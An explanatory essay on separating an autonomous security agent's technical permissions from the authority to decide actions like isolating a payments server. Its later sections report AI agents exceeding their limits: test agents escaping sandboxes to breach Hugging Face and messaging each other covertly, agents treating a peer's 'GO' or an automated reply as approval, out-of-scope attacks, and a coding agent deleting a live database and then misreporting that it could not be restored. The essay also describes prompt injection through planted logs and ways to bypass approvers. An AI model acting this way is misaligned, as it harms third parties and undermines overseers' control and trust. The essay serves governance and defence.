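# Technical Permission and Decision Authority for Autonomous Security Agents

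## Why being able to act is not the same as being allowed to decide

An autonomous security agent is an AI system that investigates security alerts and can act on an organisation's computers through software tools. It works alongside the security operations centre, the team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of what the agent reads and does passes through endpoint detection software, which runs on each laptop and server, records activity, raises alerts and carries out the security team's commands. One such command is isolation, which cuts a machine off from the network but still lets security staff manage it. Isolation is a common form of containment, which means any action that limits an attack.

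An agent needs credentials for the isolation software before it can isolate a machine, but having them does not mean the organisation has allowed it to decide when to do so. The difference matters little for an ordinary office laptop, where one employee loses a morning's work if the agent makes a mistake, but it matters a great deal for a server that the whole business depends on.

### The payments server at 02:10

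In a hypothetical case, a security agent receives an alert at 02:10 from the endpoint detection software on a server that processes a company's card payments. The alert indicates ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key. The agent has the credentials to isolate the server with a single command, but doing so would also stop card payments. If the alert is right and nobody acts, the encryption may spread to other machines. If the alert is wrong and the agent isolates the server, the company will have stopped card payments for nothing.

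Nothing technical prevents the agent from isolating a machine. The endpoint software confirms that the agent's credentials include the right to do so, then carries out the command. Engineers call this check "authorisation", which is misleading here because the check establishes only that the credentials cover the command. Whoever set up the agent's account may have granted that right with office laptops in mind.

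Technical permission, also called access authority, is what an agent's credentials and tools let it do. Decision authority is the right to decide on an action and accept its business cost, and the organisation has to give it. Either can exist without the other. The agent in the case has technical permission to isolate the payments server, but nobody has yet given it the authority to decide that card payments should stop. The manager responsible for card payments may well have that authority but no login to the security software.

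An agent's autonomy level is how independently it may use whatever authority it has. The agent might only advise, ask a person before each action, or act at once and leave a log for a later audit. Raising the level does not give the agent new authority. An engineer who switches a product from "ask" to "act" changes what will happen at 02:10, but may have no more right than the agent to stop card payments.

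The accountable person is the named role holder who must answer to the board or a regulator for what the agent does with its authority. An adviser at Splunk, which sells software to security teams, argues in TechRadar's *Trust and judgement* that named leaders are responsible for security operations and that AI systems do not change this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, likewise says that the person or organisation that deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. Both companies sell AI products, so they benefit from a rule that leaves responsibility with the customer. Even so, a company could hardly tell its regulator that the software is accountable for an outage.

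### The invoice agent

The clearest example in OpenAI's August 2026 guide is an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The organisation may already permit payments to this vendor, and the amount may be within the agent's transaction limit, so every technical check passes. OpenAI still places the renewal outside the agent's task, because signing a contract has legal consequences and nobody in the organisation authorised the commitment.

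The agent in this example has not exceeded any programmed limit. A transaction limit controls how much money can leave the account at once, but not what the payment commits the organisation to. For OpenAI, the test is whether renewing the subscription is part of the task the agent was given. The payments server raises the same problem, because credentials that let an agent isolate machines apply to every machine within their scope, regardless of what the business loses when one is disconnected.

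OpenAI compares the agent with an employee and with conventional software doing the same job. All three can process an approved invoice, but they handle the renewal differently. The employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and passes it to someone more senior. The conventional program stops because a renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and attempt the payment.

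This partly explains how organisations have managed for so long with credentials that permit more than anyone has the authority to decide. A clerk with a company card could renew many things but mostly doesn't, because the clerk knows what a contract is and would rather ask now than explain later. A script lacks that judgement but mostly works without it because its developers set the steps in advance. The Splunk adviser similarly says that older automation in security operations handled specific tasks within clear boundaries, and that failures usually came from a misfired rule, a bad configuration or a missing data source. On this account, approving an agent means delegating judgement. The agent chooses its own steps at software speed, and an organisation cannot count on it to hesitate as the clerk would or halt as the script would.

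This comparison somewhat overstates the difference. Employees sign things they shouldn't, and a badly written script can do a lot of damage while following its rules exactly. Developers can also instruct an agent to stop and ask whenever it encounters a new commitment, though OpenAI considers instructions alone a weak defence. The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough that a gap between permission and authority that did little harm with employees and scripts can do real harm with agents.

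Attackers can also exploit the gap between what an agent is able to do and what it is allowed to decide. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a log entry, so that the agent acts on them. An attacker might be able to stop a company's card payments without ransomware, by planting a log entry that causes the company's own agent to isolate the payment server. OpenAI therefore advises organisations to test that untrusted content cannot authorise sensitive actions.

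### Spending and signing powers

Companies faced the invoice agent's problem long before they had agents, because they have always employed people who can move money but should not commit the firm. According to *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, a primer from the PCAOB, the US regulator of auditors, every US-traded company has had to maintain internal accounting controls since the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. The statute, as published on the SEC's website, requires reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". Being able to operate the payment system is not authorisation of either kind. A specific authorisation covers a particular transaction, while a general one covers a class of transactions in advance, so that staff need not ask each time.

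Many companies set out these authorisations in an approval matrix, a table of who may approve what and up to which amount. Finance executives who answered a question from NeuGroup, a network for such executives, reported widely different limits. At one company, the chief financial officer can approve up to $2 million, and anything larger goes to the chief executive. At another, the chief executive is brought in only at $10 million. The executive at the first company warned that lower limits risk a bottleneck at the top. A security team would face the same bottleneck if a director had to approve every isolation, even overnight.

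These tables set limits by type of action as well as by amount. New West End Company's *Financial Approval Matrix* (2025), from a London business association, lets the finance manager release electronic payments of less than £50,000 for invoices that someone has already approved. But a contract to provide goods and services to customers needs approval from a director, an associate director or the head of finance, even if it is worth less than £25,000. A finance manager who can release a £49,000 payment therefore does not, by that authority alone, have the power to agree a £5,000 customer contract. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, made a similar distinction in its *Financial Control Procedures*, since replaced, which listed contractual commitments, disbursements and payment authorisation separately among its officers' powers.

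Signing authority can also depend on how long a commitment lasts. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Contract review and approval and signatory authority policy*, a template for company lawyers, includes a sample matrix that ties signing power to an agreement's type and duration as well as its amount. Britain's Gambling Commission counts the value of a contract over its whole life, and it treats purchase orders as legal contracts that need the same level of approval. Software that checks one payment at a time can miss that renewing a subscription at £400 a month for three years is a £14,400 commitment.

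W3C, which develops technical standards for the web, has rules that fit OpenAI's example almost exactly. Its *Contract approval and signatory authority policy* (2025), in force since August 2025, treats the renewal of an existing contract as a contract, so it must be approved by one of three senior officers or by a delegate whom those officers have accepted for particular contracts or a limited period. The policy exempts automatic subscription renewals that W3C reviews as part of its annual budget. If W3C held the document-signing service on automatic renewal and had reviewed it with the budget, the renewal could go through without a new signature. Otherwise an officer or accepted delegate would have to approve it, even if the vendor, amount and payment credentials were the same.

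OpenAI's example is therefore less clear-cut than it first appears. An agent may carry out a renewal as long as someone with the authority to make that commitment has already made it or has delegated that authority, ideally in writing.

Under W3C's rules, an officer can delegate authority and responsibility but not accountability, and stays fully accountable for whatever the delegate approves. W3C also warns that people who sign without authority may face personal financial liability or dismissal, which gives a human delegate a strong reason to check first. The threat has no obvious effect on an agent, which has no money or job to lose, so the organisation has to ensure the same caution by other means.

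### Who may disconnect a machine

The second revision of the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in August 2012 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a standard American reference on incident response, the work of dealing with an attack under way. It advised organisations to define levels of authority in their incident response policy, including the response team's authority to "confiscate or disconnect equipment". It also treated decision-making as an essential part of containment. Someone has to choose whether to shut a system down, disconnect it or disable some of its functions, and the choice is much easier if the organisation has worked out its strategies and acceptable risks beforehand. The guide's criteria for choosing included potential damage, the need to preserve evidence and the availability of services.

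The choice can also go wrong for purely technical reasons. NIST gave the example of a malicious process that regularly contacts another machine. When a responder disconnects the infected computer, the contact fails, and the process may react by encrypting or overwriting everything on the disk. The company could in principle lose its data as well as a night's card payments by isolating the payments server.

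NIST's advice on contractors came very close to the distinction between permission and authority. NIST noted that an outside incident-handling firm needs administrative privileges on critical systems to work efficiently. Yet organisations were often unwilling to let such a firm make operational decisions, such as disconnecting a web server. NIST described an arrangement in which the contractor supplies data and recommendations and the internal team makes the decision. The situation at 02:10 is nearly the same, with an AI agent in the contractor's place. The agent holds powerful credentials, but the organisation has not given it the authority to decide.

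In April 2025, the third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced that guide. It kept the principle but applied it to more of the organisation. The 2012 text referred to the response team's authority, while the revision recommends that policy state which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down technology assets. It notes that senior leadership may hold the decision on high-impact actions such as shutting down critical services. Business process owners may have valuable insights into priorities and need to stay informed, but that does not give them a veto. Contracts with outside providers should define the providers' authority to act, including any restriction on operational decisions such as immediately deactivating a service to contain an incident.

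Nelson and colleagues expect each company to settle who should decide about its payments server before an incident. *Incident response and policy*, from Jisc, the body that runs the network for British universities, explains why this is practical. Disconnecting a computer inconveniences its users, so management must authorise it, but asking management each time is often impractical or too slow. Jisc therefore recommends that management authorise common actions in advance through the security policy, which accountants would call a general authorisation.

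The shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, shows people making such a decision under pressure. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on the company's IT network. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, testified to Congress that the employee told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered work to stop in case the malware reached the network that runs the pipeline. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and by 6:10 had confirmed that all 5,500 miles were closed. The pipeline stayed shut for six days, and drivers across the Southeast bought fuel in a panic. Blount still called the shutdown the right decision and stood by his employees for doing "what they were trained to do", according to KVIA's *Colonial Pipeline CEO grilled on Capitol Hill after crippling ransomware attack*.

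A shift supervisor ordered the pipeline shut down, a decision with national consequences, and the chief executive later defended it as a matter of training. The shutdown began nearly an hour after the discovery and took about fifteen minutes. An agent with the right credentials could cut the hour's delay to seconds. That speed is a large part of the case for letting an agent decide, but it would also leave nobody time to work out whose decision it was.

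Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider configuring security products to perform some containment automatically, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised endpoint to an isolated network, while incident handlers keep the ability to choose actions by hand. OpenAI's advice on incidents that involve agents is to limit automated response to bounded containment actions that the organisation has approved in advance, and to leave material or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. The payments server is hard to place under either approach, because a single command at 02:10 would isolate an infected endpoint and also shut down a critical service. Nelson and colleagues would consider automating the first action, but they suggest that leadership may decide the second.

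## What technical permission lets an agent do

The agent can take the payments server off the network with one command, but only because of choices people made long before 02:10. Microsoft's endpoint detection product, Defender for Endpoint, is a useful example because Microsoft publishes which permission isolation requires.

### One isolation command from start to finish

The agent needs an identity so that Defender can establish who is calling it. In Microsoft's systems, this is an entry in Entra ID, a directory of the people and programs that may use an organisation's services. Ping Identity's *Microsoft Defender connector*, a guide to linking one automation product to Defender, requires a Global Administrator or Application Administrator to register the product as an application and consent to its permissions. These are technical roles, and the person who consents may never have spoken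 to the manager responsible for card payments. The agent may then use the permission without anyone looking at it again.

The application also has a credential, usually a secret string or a certificate. The agent exchanges this credential for a short-lived access token, which it attaches to each request. Defender can identify the calling application from the token, but cannot determine from it whether the agent is responding to a real attack or to an instruction that an attacker planted in a log file.

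An application's permission scopes determine what it may do. Isolating a machine requires the Machine.Isolate scope, which Microsoft's *Isolate machine* lists in two forms. The delegated form lets the agent act on behalf of a signed-in member of staff, and the application form lets it act in its own name. When a program obtains its token with a user's credentials, *Isolate machine* lists two further conditions: the user's role must include "active remediation actions", and the organisation's device-group settings must give the user access to that machine. It does not list these conditions for an application acting in its own name. An agent that works unattended will normally use the application form, because no user is signed in. It may therefore be able to isolate machines that a human analyst does not have access to.

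Once it has the token, the agent sends a request containing the machine's identifier. Cisco's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* documents a ready-made version of this call for Cisco's automation product. The software puts the token in a header, builds and sends the request, and checks whether it succeeded. None of these steps involves looking up what the machine does for the business.

After Defender accepts a request to isolate a server, it still has to pass the command to its sensor on the machine, and the sensor has to carry it out. This can fail when the machine is, in Microsoft's terms, "inactive" or has "impaired communication". If the agent reports the server as isolated as soon as Defender accepts the request, the security team may believe it has stopped the ransomware while the encryption is still spreading.

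### What a scope can and cannot express

Scopes separate one kind of action from another fairly well. *Microsoft Defender*, from the automation vendor Swimlane, lists different Defender permissions for isolating a machine, scanning it, quarantining a file, restricting what the machine can run and collecting forensic evidence. A company can therefore let an agent scan all its servers but not isolate any of them.

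However, a single permission can cover several actions. Granting Machine.Isolate, for example, may allow three. Microsoft's *Unisolate machine* lists this permission for releasing a machine, as well as it being the one for isolating it. A company might want its agent to isolate machines quickly but leave their release to a person, since releasing an infected server too early could restart the attack. It cannot set that rule through this permission alone. Microsoft also documents that the isolation call triggers a different action, network containment, on a device that Defender does not manage.

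Device groups add a second kind of limit, at least for tokens tied to a user. If the agent uses an analyst's account, an organisation could put its payments servers in one group and its office laptops in another, then give that account access only to the laptops. This would have prevented the problem at 02:10, but it would also have stopped the agent from ever isolating the payments server, even during a real attack and with the approver's consent.

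The company probably wants a conditional rule, which might let the agent isolate a payments server on its own except in the last two days of the month or while a payment batch is running. Machine.Isolate cannot include such a condition, and Defender's data would not help much in applying it. The machine record Microsoft describes includes the operating system build, network addresses, device group, tags, a risk score and an exposure level. An administrator could tag the server "payments", which would identify its purpose but not whether a batch is running at 02:10. Someone could change the tag at every month-end, but an agent with permission to edit machine records could change it too.

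The risk score is even less useful for this purpose. It gives Defender's assessment of the threat to the machine, from "none" to "high". A ransomware alert would presumably raise the score and strengthen the case for isolation, but the score does not account for the cost of stopping card payments.

Other software could enforce the month-end rule while the agent runs, by checking the calendar and the payment system before it passes the command on. The company can also make the rule less important. If another server could take over card payments within a minute, a mistaken isolation would be a nuisance, and the company could accept a much cruder scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems while maintaining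 critical services. Microsoft's partial form of isolation is less likely to help, because Microsoft lists it for Windows 10 and Windows 11, which are desktop systems. A payments server may therefore have to go offline completely or not at all.

### Who can make the isolation happen

Suppose the company adds an approval step. An enforcement point, a component outside the agent's reasoning that allows or blocks actions, now holds any command to isolate a payments server until the duty manager for payments confirms it. Whether the agent really needs that confirmation depends on everything else it can change, as well as on its permission to isolate servers.

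Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a method for working this out. The paper is an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. All three authors work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, a security company that funded the research and whose product the paper analyses. They say the method does not certify any implementation or show that a deployment is secure. But the reasoning is simple enough to check by hand, so the paper's origin matters less than it would for a set of measurements.

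Wu and colleagues use "authority" to mean a power that changes what can happen, whether or not anyone granted it legitimately. A thief with a stolen credential has authority in this sense. Decision authority is different, and their method cannot show who has it.

They distinguish nine powers that workflow diagrams tend to run together. Applied to the payments server, they look like this:

| Power | What it controls | At the payments server |
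|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Raising a request | The agent recommends isolation |
| Authorisation | Whether the rules permit the request | Defender checks for Machine.Isolate |
| Approval | Consent to this particular request | The duty manager confirms it |
| Command | Turning the request into an instruction | The agent issues the isolation command |
| Policy decision | Applying the current rules to the facts | The enforcement point determines that this server needs a confirmation |
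| Policy update | Changing the rules | Anyone who can edit the approval rule |
| Veto | Blocking an attempt | The enforcement point refuses an unconfirmed command |
| Execution | Making the isolation happen, alone or with others | Depends on who controls the other powers |
| Evidence | Producing, keeping or suppressing the record | Anyone who controls the logs |

Most discussions of approval are about the manager's row. The power to update the policy usually gets less attention, perhaps because nobody uses it on an ordinary night.

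To find out who has execution authority, Wu and colleagues group everything under common control into a "trust domain". Two programs on separate machines belong to the same domain if one administrator can change both. They then list every feasible route to the action, including routes that begin by changing a rule, resetting a credential or installing an update. For each route *w*, they write Req(*w*) for the set of domains whose cooperation the route needs. A set of parties *X* can make the action happen if

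Req(*w*) ⊆ *X* for at least one feasible route *w*,

which means that *X* includes everyone whom some route requires. *X* is a minimal sufficient set if it can make the action happen and no smaller set within it can.

In the company's design, the enforcement point holds the Defender credential and applies its rule mechanically. The agent sends the command, the manager confirms it, and the server goes offline. Req(*w*) for this route is {agent, manager}. Neither can isolate the server without the other, so {agent, manager} is a minimal sufficient set.

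Suppose the agent's credential can also edit the approval rule, perhaps because an engineer wanted the agent to tune its alert rules, which are in the same console. The agent then has a second route: it can remove the confirmation requirement and send the command. For this route, Req(*w*) is {agent}. Because {agent} is a smaller set within {agent, manager}, the pair is no longer minimal. The manager still appears in the workflow diagram and may continue to confirm requests, but the isolation no longer depends on the manager.

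The administrator of the enforcement point probably forms another minimal sufficient set, since that person controls both the rule and the stored credential. Wu and colleagues do not treat sole control as a fault in itself, and an organisation may deliberately trust one party to act alone. The problem in the example is that the company believes it has required two parties.

### Other ways around an approver

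According to Wu and colleagues, a party can defeat a restriction in four ways. It can edit the rule. It can supply everything the restriction checks for. For example, if the enforcement point looks for the word "approved" in a ticket, an agent that can write to tickets can produce its own approval. The party can also switch the restriction off while leaving the action possible, for example by forcing the enforcement point to accept every command. Or it can take a route that avoids the restriction.

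The last of these applies to the payments server as the case describes it, because the agent at 02:10 has its own credentials for isolating machines. If the company leaves Machine.Isolate on the agent's account and adds an approval step to its workflow software, the agent can still call Defender directly. The manager could refuse a request, but that would block only requests that pass through the workflow.

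Adding approvers does not necessarily help. Wu and colleagues analyse a payment system that requires two of three people to approve a release. If one identity system can recover the credentials of all three, whoever controls that system can supply both approvals, so the three people count as one domain. Security agents are unusually exposed to this problem because disabling accounts and resetting passwords are common ways to lock intruders out of stolen accounts. A company might therefore let an agent reset the duty manager's password and any second factor, and the agent could then, in principle, sign in as the manager.

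Wu and colleagues also applied the method to their employer's own product, a device that produces digital signatures. In the model they built from its design documents and source code, an ordinary signature needs five independently controlled parties, including the user and a cloud service, which must both sign the request. But the component that sends requests to the device can also replace the certificates used to check those two signatures. After the replacement, three parties are enough, and the user and cloud service are no longer among them, though the sending component still cannot produce a signature alone. The method thus revealed a weakness that a diagram of the five parties would not have shown. Most of the source material is not public and nobody has independently reproduced the analysis, so it provides little evidence of how the product behaves at a customer's site.

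The method's main weakness is that someone has to list the routes. If the company forgets a maintenance account or an old script with administrator rights, the calculation will return a reassuring but wrong answer. The calculation also doesn't estimate how likely an agent is to use a route it has. In several incidents in 2026, agents found routes that nobody had listed and used them without being told to.

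### Access that nobody meant to give

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. They ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach an internal server from which agents installed software packages, and that server had internet access to download them.

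Agents found a flaw that made the server send requests to the internet for them. They also used it to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. Over several days in July, they found exposed credentials for Hugging Face accounts, exploited previously unknown flaws and gained administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters. Many of the agents were looking for solutions to ExploitGym tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.

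OpenAI had authorised the agents to attack the software in the exercise, which did not include Hugging Face or OpenAI's own infrastructure. The exercise lacked a network barrier that would hold even if the package server failed, so the agents' permission to install packages in practice let them reach whatever that server could reach. Similarly, a security agent with no isolation permission of its own could still isolate systems by submitting jobs to an automation server that has that permission. A review of the agent's scopes would not reveal this.

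OpenAI also had software that examined its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not learn of its significance.

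Much of this account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, which says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its findings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for a separate analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the key days of the intrusion but not the early warnings in May or the agents' later move into an OpenAI cluster.

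Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed its own cases later in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had authorised attacks within a third party's test environment. A misconfiguration had left that environment connected to the open internet when everyone thought it was disconnected, so the models could reach real companies as well as simulated ones.

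Help Net Security also mentions an OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, which the prime minister confirmed in September. The agent accessed both public and non-public files. Its access to the public website gave it no right to the non-public files, but the portal's controls did not block it from reaching them.

### When an agent takes a reply for permission

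In OpenAI's account, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, noting in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure outside the task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on, noting that "GO authorization arrived". The second agent had no more right to authorise the attack than the first, but its message was enough to overcome the first agent's objection. Some other agents on the board refused to take part, so the outcome was not inevitable.

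The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found something similar in a more controlled setting. In simulations it reported on 28 September 2026, models had the opportunity to carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. After AISI changed the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

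Astra often asked for permission. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Asking gave little protection here because the reply left the decision with the model, though it ought to count in Astra's favour. If the payments agent messages the duty manager at 02:10 and receives an out-of-office reply, the company should not rely on the agent to recognise that this is not consent. The enforcement point has to accept confirmation only from the approver.

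The systems that agents could reach in these simulations were imitations. The agents were authorised to act only on the local systems on the list, and only the wording of the instructions separated these from the other reachable systems. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. It also warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The rate counts completed attacks, so some of the gap between Astra and Sol may come from a difference in skill.

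OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* makes nearly the opposite comparison, describing Astra as better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be correct, since a model may respect limits more often across ordinary situations but break them more often in a situation that gives it an incentive to. This conflict gives a company choosing a model for its security agent good reason not to rely on a vendor's overall alignment score to keep the agent within its limits.

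In an AISI incident in July, testers told agents to compromise three connected simulated environments and named several systems as out of scope, according to OpenAI, whose model was among those tested. AISI also gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. It found 19 out-of-scope actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained line of activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Some of the approaches involved trying to deceive real people. The agents had authority to attack only the simulated networks, but no technical control limited their internet access to downloading tools.

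Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases the same day. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that AISI had found in earlier cybersecurity evaluations that every model it tested sometimes took an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of tests.

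### From test environments to a company's own network

These percentages don't estimate how often a defensive agent will exceed its authority. The testers told the models to attack something, often with safeguards disabled, and sometimes gave them tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. AISI acknowledged that its July design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Misconfigurations had led some agents to conclude, wrongly, that no solution existed within the permitted scope. An agent that triages alerts on a payments server has less reason to look for a way out of its environment.

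Ordinary safeguards also appear to make a large difference. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). This is OpenAI's own measurement, and it applies to ChatGPT's setup. A company that builds a security agent on the same model supplies its own software and instructions, which may be better or worse.

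AISI's most recent test, reported in December 2026, concerns models' ability more than their inclination. It used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no account, and AISI asked them to gain administrative control of the company's research computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

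The models were doing what AISI had asked, so they did not exceed their authority. The result does weaken the assumption that an agent without a credential cannot get one, but it is hard to judge by how much. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and provided no security team to respond. A router misconfiguration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

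For most companies that deploy a security agent, the more immediate danger is that the agent already has powerful credentials and does not need to break in anywhere. In a well-known case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes. By his account, it still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

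The agent could reach the live database because it used the same database for development and production. It had no authority to change anything at the time, but the only restraint was Lemkin's instruction in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases. The payments company would rely on much the same protection as Lemkin if it told its agent to leave the payments server alone but kept the Machine.Isolate permission on the agent's account.

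## How an organisation delegates the decision

Before the payments company can give its agent authority to isolate the payments server, someone at the company has to hold that authority. In most companies, that authority starts with the board of directors, which approves the main policies and decides how much disruption and loss the company will accept. The board delegates running the company to a chief executive, who divides the work among other executives. One of them, often a chief operating officer, runs day-to-day services. The head of payments reports to that executive and is the business owner of card payments, meaning the manager responsible for the service that the server supports. A security chief, usually titled chief information security officer, is responsible for protecting all the company's systems.

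The agent is last in this chain. The company delegates authority to it through a grant, which records what the agent may decide, within what limits and until what date.

Companies already keep a similar record for people. Plurilock, a security company, describes a "response authority matrix", a document that sets out who can make which decisions during a security incident. A junior analyst can use it to see when to act alone and when to escalate. Plurilock says it should specify, for example, whether a security engineer can shut down a critical server at 2 a.m. A company that has settled such questions for its engineers has already decided much of what it needs to decide for its agent.

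### Where the authority has to come from

Nobody can delegate a power they do not hold. A finance manager who may approve payments of up to £50,000 cannot authorise a deputy to approve £60,000. Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist whose 2026 framework for granting authority to agents appears below, applies the same rule between agents. An agent that may draft emails but not send them does not gain the right to send by passing its draft to an agent that can.

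A person who holds a power may not have the right to delegate it. A company that authorises its security chief to stop card payments in an emergency may be relying on that person's judgement, and may not have intended software to make the decision. The company's delegation to the security chief should therefore state whether the chief may pass the decision to an agent.

The security chief controls the endpoint software and can give the agent's account technical permission to isolate every server in the company, through Machine.Isolate. A security chief who has no authority to stop card payments cannot delegate that authority to the agent. Delegation can also fail at lower levels. According to INFORMS (2026), a society for operations research, the most common early failure is individual product or engineering teams deploying agents while nobody has a view of the whole organisation's exposure.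 An engineer who connects an agent to the isolation software in this way may be three or four levels below anyone who could authorise an outage.

An organisation hands over more when it delegates to an agent than when it delegates to a script. If the head of payments approves a script that isolates the server whenever a particular alert appears, the head of payments has made the decision and the script only carries it out. If the head of payments instead approves an agent that may isolate the server, kill a suspicious process or keep watching, the agent chooses what to do when the alert appears. In a policy paper on cyber defence, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) treat this shift in who decides as the critical distinction for policy. They add that rules and human oversight still tightly constrain most real deployments, especially in critical infrastructure, so few agents yet have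 that much freedom.

### Whether the security chief can decide alone

A security chief may authorise an agent to stop card payments only if someone with power over card payments has first given the chief that power. Whether a company should allow this is debatable.

The main argument for delegating the decision is speed. *After Mythos* (Andress, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a white paper with about 50 co-authors, many of them security chiefs, cites figures from the security firm CrowdStrike. The fastest intruder in 2025 took 27 seconds to move on from the first compromised machine. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. A duty manager woken by a phone call could easily spend four minutes understanding what they are being asked to decide. *After Mythos* argues that approval chains and authority structures hold defenders back, and calls for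 "pre-approved business-impact authority for automated responses".

Darktrace's *To be XOR not to be* describes an attack on a customer that had not delegated the decision. The customer had set Darktrace's response software to wait for human confirmation. XorDDoS malware attacked in the early hours, when probably nobody was available to confirm a response, and the attack succeeded. Darktrace, which sells the software, claims that it would have prevented the infection entirely if the customer had let it act alone. That is hard to verify from outside, but it is plausible that the approval requirement helped the attack succeed, because an unanswered request stops the software from acting just as a refusal would.

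Another argument concerns fairness. Fastly's *Accountability without control is breaking security leadership* observes that after a breach, people judge security chiefs on whether they had the visibility and authority to act. If ransomware spreads from the payments server while the head of payments is asleep, the security chief will probably have to explain why nobody stopped it.

The argument from speed is weaker than those figures make it seem. Twenty-seven seconds was the fastest case in a year and is a poor guide to the ordinary one. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that "machine speed" describes a very small subset of attacks, and that people tend to carry out the most damaging attacks at least partly by hand. The company may have time to spend ten minutes reaching a manager during such an attack, but nobody can be sure at 02:10 which kind of attack it is.

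The argument for letting the business owner decide is that the head of payments will bear the consequences of an outage, and is also more likely to know whether a payment batch is running or what the company has promised its customers. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara, vice-president of industry strategy at the security company Illumio, argues that the business leader who approved the use of an agent should own the outcome. The security chief should own the guardrails, which include what the agent can access, what it is allowed to do and how quickly someone can stop it. He thinks it is a mistake to make security the default owner of business decisions, and says this happens when a company names nobody else.

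His division suits the invoice agent well, because the finance leader who would have approved it would also bear the cost of a bad contract. It is harder to apply to a security agent, because the security chief probably approved its use but the payments department suffers the outage. "What it's allowed to do" is also broad enough to cover whether the agent may stop card payments. Nandakumara's principle gives a sensible answer for the payments server only if the company treats each critical service as a separate use of the agent, so that the head of payments must approve its use on that server.

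The head of payments should not have an unlimited veto either. If the ransomware spreads from the payments server to payroll and the warehouse, the delay will harm other departments, and the head of payments has little reason to consider their losses. A security chief has the opposite bias, because a missed attack is likely to do more damage to their career than a night without card payments would. These biases are a good reason for someone senior to both, such as the chief operating officer, to settle the matter beforehand.

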